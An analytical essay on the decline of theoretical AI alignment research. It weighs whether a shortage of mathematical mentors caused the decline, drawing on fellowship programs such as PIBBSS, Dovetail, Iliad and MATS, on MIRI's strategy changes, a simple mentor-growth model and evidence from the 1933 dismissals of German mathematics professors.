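Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the 2023 program, accepted 18 fellows and had 11 mentors. Most mentors took one fellow and some took two. A handful of fellows worked without a mentor, which the organizers allowed only when they were excited about the proposed research and had good evidence that the person could work alone. They thought this arrangement went well and could "partially alleviate the mentorship bottleneck" in the field.

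Some fellows who had mentors hardly needed them. One mentor said a project had gone about as well as it could with very little guidance, because the fellow sent pages of useful mathematical and philosophical ideas every week. Another mentor learned a new theorem from a fellow. It connected an agent's willingness to keep its own decision procedure with its willingness to stick to earlier plans.

The typical fellow that year was finishing a PhD or already a postdoc, and fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than in 2022. This suggests a shortage of mentors holds back beginners much more than people who already know how to do research. The organizers chose which comments to publish, so other mentors may have had to do more.

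Only some of the 18 fellows were theorists. At least three worked on agent foundations: Martín Soto looked for an algorithm that makes decisions without updating on evidence in the usual way, Cecilia Wood modeled agents that can change their own goals, and Aysja Johnson worked toward a theory of abstraction. Others wrote about liability law or compared groups of language models to army ants.

The organizers were pleasantly surprised by how many fellows stayed committed to AI risk. Some published relevant work, taught university courses on AI safety, joined other fellowships or became full-time research affiliates of PIBBSS. PIBBSS (2026) counts more than 73 alumni since 2022 and says they went to AI labs, government, universities and independent research, but it doesn't say how many were doing theory.

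A lack of money doesn't seem to have stopped this program from growing. Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records three grants from Open Philanthropy in May 2025, totaling $1,686,290. For summer 2026, PrincInt offered $4,000 a month plus housing support in London. It then advertised its first winter program, in Cape Town, with about 20 places, $3,000 a month, and free accommodation.

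### Four fellows at Dovetail

Dovetail is a much smaller program that does only agent foundations. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, started it in September 2024 with $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. That was less than one Anthropic fellow's four-month stipend. In *Work with me on agent foundations*, he offered $25 an hour for about 20 hours a week over three months, and described the research as purely mathematical.

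Fourteen people applied. Dovetail interviewed four and accepted three, and a fourth fellow came from Altair's earlier AI Safety Camp project. Altair was "blown away by the quality of applicants" and wished he had more money to give out. But he noticed that the applicants fell into two groups, those who already cared about agent foundations and those who seemed to be applying to anything related to AI.

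Altair rejected some applicants because they weren't interested in agent foundations or were too weak in mathematics, and others because they were too advanced in mathematics or in their careers for him to help. He had described himself in the advertisement as equivalent to a second-year graduate student in mathematics. Rejecting applicants for being too advanced is unusually direct evidence of a shortage of senior mathematical mentors, but it comes from a single round with 14 applicants, and Altair didn't say how many he rejected for this reason.

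Supervising the fellows he accepted was also a problem. He let them choose the projects they liked best, so all four worked on different things, and he couldn't keep up with the technical details of every project. He later thought some would have been equally happy on a shared project. To get them more feedback, he invited outside researchers to the group's online chat. The fellows also organized their own meetings to read papers and textbooks.

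By mid-February 2025, Dovetail had paid its fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work. The fellows had written four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two posts with ideas they hadn't yet formalized, but no papers. Altair found that newcomers still needed about three months to learn enough agent foundations to start, so he extended the program by four months. The fellows had worked fewer hours than he had budgeted for, so he had enough money for the extension, but he couldn't yet offer anyone a year of full-time work.

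He thought projects of this length that did produce papers mostly had an experimental core, or a leader who had done enough earlier research to hand out small pieces of it. He also partly blamed himself, because he knew of people who had produced similar theoretical results in three months.

Dovetail's next grant came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. In 2025 Dovetail, which now had two leaders, advertised for roughly four to six fellows at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year. Fellowships would last ten weeks, and some would then continue for up to a year. Applicants were expected to be ready for graduate-level mathematical research, but they did not need to know agent foundations.

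One suggested project started from a recent theorem about world models. Roughly, the theorem is that if an agent can achieve every goal in a certain large set, its policy must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. The task was to find a more plausible set of goals for which this is still true. According to Dovetail, Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow from that period, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the world.

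A mathematician can start on a problem like this fairly quickly, because somebody has already chosen the definitions. Collecting such problems may be the most useful thing a mentor can do, and it takes less time than checking every proof.

In April 2026 the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) circulated an advertisement for another Dovetail round. The listed requirement was strong mathematical research ability, regardless of experience in AI safety. According to *Research Fellowship (2026)*, only people based in the UK could apply. Public money had therefore expanded the program but restricted who could join.

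### Whether physicists would do better

Altair's fellows had to learn alignment from someone who was still learning graduate mathematics. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth proposed recruiting people who were already at about the level of a physics postdoc.

Wentworth's main example was the first ILIAD conference, a meeting on theoretical alignment that Iliad planned for more than 100 researchers in Berkeley in late summer 2024. The speakers included Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and the physicist James Crutchfield. Wentworth thought most attendees could see ways to start on the hardest problems, and that many were making progress. He wanted newly recruited physicists to form a community mostly separate from the rest of the field, so that they wouldn't drift toward easier work. He didn't think a doctorate was essential, and has only an undergraduate degree.

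One commenter, who had recruited for AI safety in France, replied that people had more or less tried this and it hadn't worked. One example was Scott Aaronson, a leading theoretical computer scientist who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI but, in the commenter's view, had mostly applied techniques he already knew and hadn't helped much. The commenter had also organized a symposium on corrigibility (how to build an AI system that lets people correct it) for medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Those who succeeded in the field over the long term were motivated people who shared their work online and had often already read a lot about AI risk, rather than these students.

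Someone who seems to have worked with the organizer disagreed, arguing that Wentworth meant physicists with research experience who were willing to work on alignment, and that the French groups had never tried to recruit PhD students. The organizer had anticipated part of this objection, and said that even if his students were too young, his experience was better evidence than speculation.

Neither side's cases test the proposal well. Most people who attend a conference on alignment theory have already found something to do in it, so ILIAD can't show what would happen if you recruited physicists at random. Aaronson is only one case. The symposium selected students for talent, but they lacked the years of study Wentworth considers so important.

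The PIBBSS fellowship is closer to what he had in mind, because it recruits people with research experience from outside the field. By the organizers' account, its 2023 results were moderately encouraging. But PIBBSS also chose people who wanted to work on AI risk, so its results are compatible with the French organizer's view that motivation matters a great deal. A better test would compare experienced physicists with and without that motivation.

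### Kosoy's room for mathematicians

Kosoy agreed with much of Wentworth's post, but didn't think people needed a background in physics. In a comment, she wrote that her research program had significant room for strong mathematicians who were good at fairly concrete problems, even if they contributed little to the conceptual side. But she thought contributors should mostly have skills and knowledge at the level of a PhD or higher.

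Kosoy had work to offer and apparently not enough suitable people to do it, whereas at Dovetail suitable people applied and the mentor couldn't help some of them. Both can be true, since the best mathematicians may not have known about Kosoy's program, or may have preferred a university job. By "room", Kosoy meant how many people her research could use, and someone still had to pay them.

She also wanted theorists to have their own organizations, conferences and training programs, and perhaps their own academic labs and journals. The organizers of ILIAD built much of this over the next two years.

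### From a conference to a school

Iliad planned a second conference for more than 100 people in August 2025 and a third for 150 to 200 people a year later. Tickets were free. Udell also announced a five-day agent foundations conference for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Iliad now describes itself as an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in AI alignment and is helping to start a journal.

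Iliad's first research program was a joint pilot with PIBBSS. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* offered six weeks in London or online, with a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. It was open to PhD students, postdocs and people with equivalent experience. Residents would write a research proposal with a mentor and get help looking for further funding. In 2026 Iliad replaced the residency with a month-long course, the Iliad Intensive, and a three-month research fellowship.

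Iliad chose 16 of 40 applicants for the April 2026 Intensive, looking mainly for mathematical expertise. It paid each participant $5,000 toward travel and housing. Participants studied for about six and a half hours a day, five days a week, and covered a new subject each day. One of the 20 days covered agent foundations. Other days covered singular learning theory, reinforcement learning, debate and an introduction to machine-learning engineering.

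Iliad's admission bar was much lower than a physics postdoc. Someone who had taken calculus and probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, asked whether this was enough. Iliad answered that they would probably have got into the April group. In the comments under Iliad's *Announcing*, another reader asked about a physics degree plus some proof-based coursework and was told that this was sufficient and "Claude can fill in the rest".

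The first Intensive accepted 40 percent of its applicants, while MATS made offers to at most about 5 percent of the people who chose its Theory track that summer. The two pools aren't really comparable, because ticking an extra box on the MATS application took almost no effort and Iliad's course was new. But if hundreds of strong mathematicians had been looking for any way into alignment, it's a bit surprising that only 40 people applied. Perhaps most of them had never heard of the course, which was one of Iliad's reasons for publicizing it.

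Iliad then expanded quickly, scheduling six Intensives for 2026. These would have had places for about 100 people even if each had been as small as the first. In *Announcing* (2026), Iliad said it would select applicants for the fall programs by estimated mathematical strength, and offered research fellows $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Iliad (2026) later added three more fellowship groups, starting in October, November and December, citing its "current applicant count and quality" as one reason.

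If Iliad was right about the quality, there were more good applicants than the spring numbers suggested, and they applied once there was a program to apply to. Iliad must also have expected to find mentors for three extra groups at short notice. That would have been difficult if mathematically trained mentors were as scarce as they seemed at Dovetail. But Iliad has a much larger network, including the roughly 15 researchers who wrote the Intensive's materials. It's too early to know how many of the 2026 fellows will stay in theory.

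### The theory streams at MATS

MATS, which had once trained mostly theorists, also recruited them for a separate track in autumn 2026. It describes the track's methods as "largely paper, pen, and proof" and asks for serious mathematical maturity, independence, and clear writing about abstract ideas. Some strong candidates have come from theoretical physics, computer science, or the more formal parts of philosophy and economics rather than from mathematics. The work differs considerably between streams.

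| Stream | What it asks for | Regular time with mentors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abram Demski | Both philosophical and mathematical skill | One hour alone and a two-hour group meeting each week |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | A strong mathematical background and mathematical maturity | At least one hour a week, often two or three |
| Timaeus, theoretical side | Research experience in a field such as mathematics or theoretical physics | A weekly team meeting, and an individual meeting every other week |

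Demski studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems. He says an applicant's fit is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. On an invented scale from 1 to 10, someone with 9 in mathematics and 2 in philosophy would get 18, while someone with 5 in each would get 25. A brilliant mathematician might still be acceptable, but could struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are worth having. Kosoy could apparently use such a person more easily, because she had more concrete problems to give them.

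ARC's fellows don't need to bring a research direction. ARC proposes projects that suit both its goals and the fellow's interests, and most fellows work on several. They spend about a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. Fellows in Berkeley work in ARC's offices, so they can get help from more than one person.

Timaeus applies singular learning theory to interpretability and alignment. It doesn't expect applicants to know the theory in advance, but by default it looks for publications as evidence of research ability. It asks applicants who want to do more experiments for research experience and machine-learning engineering skills at about the level of an ARENA graduate. A mathematician can therefore join without being an engineer, though a willingness to run experiments helps.

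These mentors offer somewhat more time than many experimenters do. MATS tells all its fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and several experimental streams in summer 2026 offered about that much. If a theory mentor spends three hours a week on each fellow instead of one, they can take only a third as many fellows in the same time. But Demski's two-hour meeting is for the whole group, so an extra fellow doesn't add two hours to his week. The difference is probably too small to explain why there are so few theorists.

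The Theory track is also broader than its name suggests, with streams on interpretability methods, the moral status of AI systems, and ways to improve human reasoning, where the mentor usually wants people with software experience. Several of these streams are not aimed at people who prove theorems. MATS expects every fellow to have something concrete after ten weeks, such as a paper, a write-up or a formal result, but it acknowledges that theory often takes longer and expects many fellows to continue afterward.

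### Who employs them afterward

The best-known employers of mathematicians in alignment, ARC, Timaeus and Simplex, are all small, and ARC and Timaeus have advertised only a few research jobs at a time. Iliad hopes to help start more organizations like Timaeus and Simplex, which would create more jobs.

These three employers could hire only a small fraction of the roughly 100 people a year who could pass through the Iliad Intensive. Not all participants need jobs there, since some will go on to a fellowship and others can return to a university or take an experimental job. Even so, training places seem to have grown much faster in number than permanent theory jobs.

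Being able to mentor people doesn't guarantee a job either. Demski was out of work after leaving MIRI in 2024, and was running a MATS stream in 2026.

### Public money for theory

Government grants might make up for some of the missing jobs. A grant from ARIA let Dovetail go from paying people by the hour to offering some of them a year's work, though neither of Dovetail's advertisements gives the size of the grant. ARIA also has a larger program, Safeguarded AI, which aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety.

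In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, set up the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, wrote that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other areas of theory working on safety, including people new to the field. The institute also planned an invitation-only conference in London that October, which Irving advertised on a discussion site for users of the proof language Lean. Many of the site's readers are mathematicians who may never have looked at an alignment forum.

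The £15 million fund also covers software verification and other work, so not all of it was for theorists. But theory is cheap enough that a small part of the fund could matter. A tenth of the money would support about 40 theorists for one year at Dovetail's rate of £36,000, before overheads. The 2025 list of safety organizations had only 12 theorists at active groups. A grant can also pay an established professor, who already has students and an office and can supervise newcomers in mathematics while learning about alignment.

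## Did a shortage of mathematical mentors cause the decline?

A shortage of mentors could have started theory's decline or merely resulted from it. Theory could also have first lost people for another reason and then had too few left to train replacements. These explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | What should come first | Applicants and places | Effect of adding mentors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
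| A shortage of mentors caused the decline | Mentors are scarce while jobs and money are still available | Programs turn away capable people from the start | More people stay in theory |
| Something else caused it, and mentors left too | Employers, funders or theorists lose interest while there are still enough mentors | Theory places stay empty, or trainees leave for other work | Little lasting change |
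| An initial loss led to a shortage, which made it worse | Interest falls first and mentors become scarce later | Programs turn away capable people mainly in later years | More people stay, if there are jobs for them |

### How a group of mentors grows or shrinks

A simple model helps to show why the number of theorists can't settle the question. Each year some mentors leave, and some of the people they trained become mentors:

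Mentors next year = mentors now × (1 − d + kc)

Here d is the share of mentors who leave each year, k is the number of trainees per mentor, and c is the share of trainees who become mentors. The number of mentors grows if kc is larger than d and shrinks if kc is smaller.

The values in this example are invented. Suppose there are ten mentors, with d = 0.1, k = 3 and c = 0.1. In the first year, one mentor leaves and three of the 30 trainees become mentors, which makes 12. After six years there are about 30. With d = 0.2, k = 1 and c = 0.1, two mentors leave in the first year and one of the ten trainees becomes a mentor, which makes nine. After six years there are about five.

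| Situation | d | k | c | Mentors after six years, starting from ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | 0.1 | 3 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Few trainees per mentor | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Few jobs for trainees | 0.2 | 4 | 0.025 | 5 |

The last two rows have the same decline because kc is 0.1 in both. In one, each mentor can supervise only one person. In the other, mentors train 40 people in the first year, but 39 of them don't become mentors, perhaps because nobody will pay them to do theory. To tell the two apart, you'd have to look at how many good applicants can't get in and what trainees do afterward.

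The remedies also differ. Doubling the number of trainees per mentor would stop the decline in the second row. It would not help in the third row if the field had only one new theory job a year, because twice as many trainees would compete for that job. With a fixed number of new jobs a year, the number of mentors eventually settles at the number of new jobs divided by d. One new job a year and d = 0.2 would support five mentors, however many people they trained.

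Even the growing group in the first row, at 20 percent a year, would only keep up with the rest of the field.

Real values of k are available for MATS, but not for theorists separately. Rocket and colleagues counted 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, or about three fellows per mentor. MATS (2025) reports 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, or about 1.7 fellows per mentor. (A mentor who takes part in both of a year's rounds trains twice as many that year.) MATS and the rest of the experimental field kept growing while k fell, because new mentors kept arriving.

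### MIRI had theorists and money

The order of events at MIRI suggests that a shortage of mentors did not start the decline. MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013, then moved its main effort to engineering-heavy research in 2017, when it still had several senior theorists. It did not try to expand the agent foundations team in 2021 or 2022.

MIRI, the main employer of theorists, wasn't short of money either. MIRI (2024) reported that it hadn't run a formal fundraiser since 2019, because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its research ambitions. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It therefore had people who could have supervised newcomers and money to pay them, but chose to do other things.

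However, a lack of supervision may have kept theory small before then. MIRI had mostly wanted mathematicians who could work almost independently. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI wrote that it often suggested Redwood Research, which mainly did experiments, to researchers and engineers who didn't obviously fit its own "far more unusual and constrained research niches". If MIRI had had more people with time to supervise, some of those it pointed to Redwood might have become theorists.

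### When MATS had nine theorists

MATS's winter 2022–23 round, for which it announced nine theorists, is probably the best test of what happens when a program adds theory mentors. Six of the nine didn't return the next summer, so the departure rate d was about two-thirds for a single round. If each of the nine had mentored three fellows, 22 percent of those fellows would have had to become theory mentors within six months to replace the six who left. No training program could be expected to do that, especially for a kind of research that takes years to learn. The number of theory mentors at MATS fell suddenly because existing mentors stopped mentoring, and some of them later came back.

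What happened to the fellows also suggests that mentors weren't the only constraint. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a team that started at MIRI in September 2022 with Thomas Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen a little later. Theorists trained newcomers and an employer that did theoretical work took them on, which is how mentoring is supposed to help a field.

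But Kwa worked there full-time for only about six months, and part-time for another six. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa*, he then did interpretability research through MATS before joining METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. Larsen moved into policy. A mentor and a paid position weren't enough to keep them in theory, though they are only two people and had unusually good opportunities elsewhere.

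Kwa described his team's mentoring as loose, so the team may also have needed more help than it got. If so, counting the theorists who had mentors overstates how much supervision they received.

### Why theorists left

Kwa seems to have doubted that MIRI's kind of work was useful. Much of it was "deconfusion", the search for clear concepts for problems that people don't yet know how to state. A commenter on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* disagreed with many of his claims and strongly favored investing in early-stage deconfusion. But the commenter thought it made sense for Kwa to turn to more concrete problems if deconfusion hadn't seemed that useful to him.

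Another former MIRI researcher, in *Retrospective 12 [sic] Months Since MIRI*, described trying to decide between MIRI's style of research and others. The researcher found a question that the choice depended on and a way to test it by experiment, then looked for collaborators online. Someone suggested making it a project at SPAR, the part-time remote program, and the researcher soon had four "surprisingly qualified and skilled mentees" from its applicants. A person still deciding what kind of research to do could therefore become a mentor for an experimental project quite quickly. That would be much harder in agent foundations, where the mentor would first need a problem that four newcomers could work on.

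Jan Leike moved from theory to empirical research earlier. His PhD was on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns by trial and error with unlimited computing power. By December 2019, when he appeared on the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, he was leading a team at DeepMind and doing empirical research on recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. He later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. When someone like Leike makes this move, a potential mentor in theory becomes one in experimental research. GPT-3 didn't exist in 2019, so large language models can't have started this shift.

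Some people stayed in theory but didn't recommend it to others. One theorist wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that theory was their comparative advantage, but that an additional person would generally do more good by helping slow AI development and deployment. A newcomer who took this advice would leave theory even if a mentor were available.

Abram Demski's case differs because MIRI ended his job while he still wanted to do the work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he wrote that several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research. Theoretical alignment lost a funded position, and for a while it could easily have lost him as a mentor too.

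Most of these reasons have little to do with mentors. But the sample is biased, because people who reach MIRI or lead a team are much more likely to explain their choices in public than beginners who gave up after failing to find a supervisor. These explanations are therefore decent evidence of why potential mentors left, but not of why newcomers never started.

### Slow results and less time

MIRI's leaders thought theoretical results were coming too slowly. Garrabrant's progress scores for 2018 were already mostly low, and by the end of 2024 MIRI was saying that alignment had been progressing "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

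Whether research is too slow depends on how much time people think they have. MIRI polled most of its researchers in fall 2023, and their median expected time until artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) was nine years, according to MIRI's 2024 strategy. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52. Some of MIRI's staff had already thought it would come soon, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than they had expected.

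Training theorists seems less worthwhile to people who expect advanced AI soon. Suppose it takes three years to learn enough to do useful theoretical work. Someone who expects advanced AI in 30 years would spend a tenth of the remaining time learning, but someone who expects it in nine years would spend a third. Training mentors takes even longer to produce results, because their students then need several more years to become useful. A leader who thinks this way might have good theorists on staff and still not ask them to train anyone.

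Short timelines don't automatically favor experiments, though. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to think that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should try to enhance human cognition first. MIRI prioritized policy rather than machine learning. Short timelines combined with faster results from experiments better explain why much of the rest of the field moved toward empirical research.

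One commenter on MIRI's strategy argued that it was much too early to be pessimistic. They guessed that only 10 to 20 people had tried to come up with original approaches to the problem, many with similar assumptions, so their lack of success wasn't strong evidence that others would fail. Conceptual progress can also come suddenly, as it did for Einstein and Darwin. The commenter worried about a growing push toward policy and already developed agendas, and wanted more people working from different starting points.

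Another reader, commenting on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, asked why an organization that wanted to pause AI development would give up research that could use the extra time. This is a good objection to explaining the decision by short timelines alone. MIRI would have had more reason to keep its theorists if it had expected a pause to succeed, but it thought success was unlikely and had also lost confidence in the research.

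MIRI's secrecy may have caused some of the slowness. Demski thought secret research was considerably slower because it lacked the feedback that public research gets. He had also found it hard to see how secret work would eventually help anyone. Secrecy could have made theory look worse than it was, even to the researchers doing it.

### Language models and funders

Language models are the most obvious reason experimental research grew so much after 2020. They also changed what some existing researchers, such as Alex Turner, wanted to work on. These two effects explain much of the fall in theory's share of alignment research.

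The arrival of language models doesn't fully explain why theory stayed so small in absolute terms. Mathematicians could still prove theorems, and new theories such as singular learning theory have benefited from having networks to test. Language models could have drawn people who would never have done theory into empirical work without reducing the number of theorists. That number would fall only if existing theorists changed their minds about doing theory, or if newcomers who would have become theorists chose empirical work instead. Both probably happened, but there is much better evidence for the first.

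The effect of funders is harder to judge. The Long-Term Future Fund supported both theorists and career-changers in 2019, and MIRI had plenty of money when it stopped trying to grow its team. But by summer 2023, funders' preferences were influencing which mentors MATS chose, and in 2024 Demski was looking for grants. Funders probably didn't start the decline, but they may have made it harder to recover from. They could also have been responding to the same slow results that discouraged MIRI.

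These causes are difficult to separate because they reinforced each other. GPT-4 both shortened some people's timelines and gave them better experiments to run. If those people had also seen little progress in theory, even they may have no clear answer as to which consideration made them leave.

### Newcomers without mentors in 2023

By late 2023, people who wanted to expand agent foundations were complaining about a lack of mentors. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* (2023) is a conversation among three of them. One described many junior people who had read plenty about alignment but had no mentors, and many experienced academics who knew nothing about alignment. Another thought young researchers were wasting much of their talent reinventing things that people in other fields already knew.

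One suggestion was "Reverse MATS", a program that would send a junior person who knew the alignment literature to assist an expert in a field such as information theory or complexity science. This reversed the usual arrangement, in which newcomers learned from a senior alignment researcher. The expert would supply research experience, and the assistant would point out problems that people in alignment already knew about. For example, an expert could build a whole research program on the mistaken assumption that an AI system always adopts the goal its designers rewarded in training.

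Another participant doubted that junior assistants should be central to the plan. Academics would first need to see how their own knowledge applied to alignment, and organizers would have to approach them individually or meet them at workshops. Organizers had no good introduction to send them that made a simple case for basic research on agency. A third participant thought ideas would persuade academics better than money would. Academics would have to believe the problem was interesting and solvable with methods they already knew.

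The participants in this conversation described people who wanted to learn and couldn't find supervisors, which supports the idea of a shortage after 2022. But none of the participants estimated how many of those people were good enough, and the participants also had a particular interest in making the field larger.

Mathematics may be only part of what a mentor needs. In *Agent foundations*, a theorist describes the work as using mathematical methods to understand something in the real world, while still trying to work out which mathematical objects are the right ones. There are many thousands of mathematically trained professors, so the shortage would be much easier to fix if mentors needed only mathematics.

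### When German students lost their professors

Better evidence that losing senior researchers harms their students comes from outside alignment. On April 7, 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German university professors. In 1933 and 1934, universities dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of 17, while many departments lost nobody.

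Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these dismissals to study 690 people who received mathematics PhDs in Germany between 1923 and 1938. Such studies are usually hard to interpret because good students choose good departments, so their later success might have little to do with their professors. The dismissals, however, changed the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students' ability.

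Waldinger scored each professor by the average yearly citations to papers they published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932. A department's quality was the average of its professors' scores. If three professors scored 1, 2 and 3, the department scored 2, and dismissing the lowest scorer would raise that to 2.5. Some departments did shrink while their average rose, as at the technical university in Aachen, which lost three of its seven professors.

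He then compared changes in students' results across departments, using only the changes in quality that came from dismissals. He also allowed for permanent differences between departments and for anything that affected a whole year's graduates.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation higher faculty quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
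| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large. Becoming a professor is similar to becoming a mentor in the mentor model, so a loss of one standard deviation in quality could cut c from about 19 percent to about 9 percent. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), Waldinger ruled out having fewer professors per student as the sole cause of the harm. Losing the best professors mattered more than having larger classes.

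Established researchers were much less affected. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs, and found no evidence that losing colleagues in their department, even very good ones, made them less productive. A version of the study, also titled *Peer Effects in Science*, found that professors' productivity did depend strongly on having good co-authors. Unlike students, who need a good department nearby, professors can work with people elsewhere. This fits the experience of the PIBBSS fellowship, where researchers with PhDs often needed little supervision.

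The dismissals also did lasting damage. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared them with the destruction of university buildings in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of scientists reduced research output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect didn't last. Agent foundations needs very little equipment, so in this respect it resembles 1930s mathematics more than experimental alignment does.

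If alignment theory lost its best mentors, its newcomers probably suffered. But the dismissed German professors Waldinger studied mostly wanted to continue, and their subject was thriving, whereas alignment theorists often stopped because they, or the people paying them, had lost confidence in the work. Waldinger's method is convincing because the professors' departures weren't caused by a decline in their subject, so his results can't show what started the decline in alignment theory.

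A German student also typically spent about three years on a dissertation, much longer than a fellowship. Most dismissed professors emigrated quickly and could no longer supervise their old students, whereas someone who leaves MIRI can still answer questions on a forum. Waldinger also compared students with each other. If the number of professorships was roughly fixed, a student from Göttingen who failed to get one may have left it open for a student from elsewhere. His estimate for professorships therefore doesn't show how much German mathematics as a whole shrank.

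### Too many mentors and too few supervisors

MATS turns away most people who apply to be mentors, but employers told MATS they couldn't hire more juniors because they had too few people to supervise them. Both can be true because a MATS mentor and a supervisor at work do quite different jobs.

A mentor might spend 12 hours on a fellow, at an hour a week for 12 weeks. Someone who manages a junior employee for four hours a week spends about 200 hours every year. The 87 people who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 were willing to take about 223 fellows between them. At 12 hours each, that comes to about 2,700 hours, enough to supervise only about 13 employees for a year. Four hours a week is a guess, and many mentors surely spend more than the one-hour minimum, but the difference would still be large.

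MATS also does some of the work that an employer would otherwise have to do. Its staff recruit and pay the fellows, and its research managers help fellows set goals and help mentors track their progress, according to MATS's slides on the program. Kidd argued on Haimes's podcast, Into AI Safety, that people building the field were overlooking Amplifiers, the people best at managing researchers. A good researcher with a few spare hours can be a useful mentor without being able to run a team.

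The surplus of prospective mentors at MATS was also mostly in experimental research, and extra experimenters don't help someone who needs feedback on a definition of trust between agents.

This makes the mentor model harder to interpret. A shortage of mentors in fellowships lowers k, but a shortage of supervisors at employers lowers c, because trainees can't get the jobs in which they would become senior. The lack of theory jobs could therefore result partly from a shortage of experienced theorists, or it could mean that few organizations want theory done. Advertised jobs that stayed open for lack of a supervisor would support the first explanation, whereas MIRI's decision not to expand supports the second.

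### How well each explanation fits

A shortage of mentors probably didn't start the decline. MIRI turned toward engineers while it had theorists and money, MATS had plenty of theory mentors in 2022, and many of the people who left gave other reasons. A shortage better explains the years before 2018, when MIRI could only use people who needed very little direction. It may also help explain why theory never became large enough to withstand one employer changing its priorities.

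The idea that mentors left along with everyone else explains the start of the decline much better. Slow results and shorter timelines best explain MIRI's choices, while language models and the jobs that came with them best explain what most newcomers did. If these were the only causes, theory programs should have had trouble finding good applicants by 2026. But theory streams at MATS ranked more people than received offers, and Dovetail had earlier rejected some applicants for being too advanced for its mentor.

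An initial loss followed by a shortage of mentors fits the order of events best, and it also fits Waldinger's finding that students suffer for a long time after their best professors leave. It is unclear how much the shortage added to the decline. Some of the applicants on MATS's waiting list may have preferred experiments. Iliad also planned several new fellowship groups at short notice in 2026, so potential mentors may be easier to find than they seemed.

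Iliad's expansion also shows why more mentors might not be enough. Its courses could teach about 100 people a year. If there are 20 theory mentors and a tenth of them leave each year (d = 0.1), two trainees a year have to become mentors to replace them, and six have to do so for theory to keep pace with a field growing at 20 percent. It seems quite possible to find six good people among 100 trainees, but finding six permanent theory jobs every year would be much harder.
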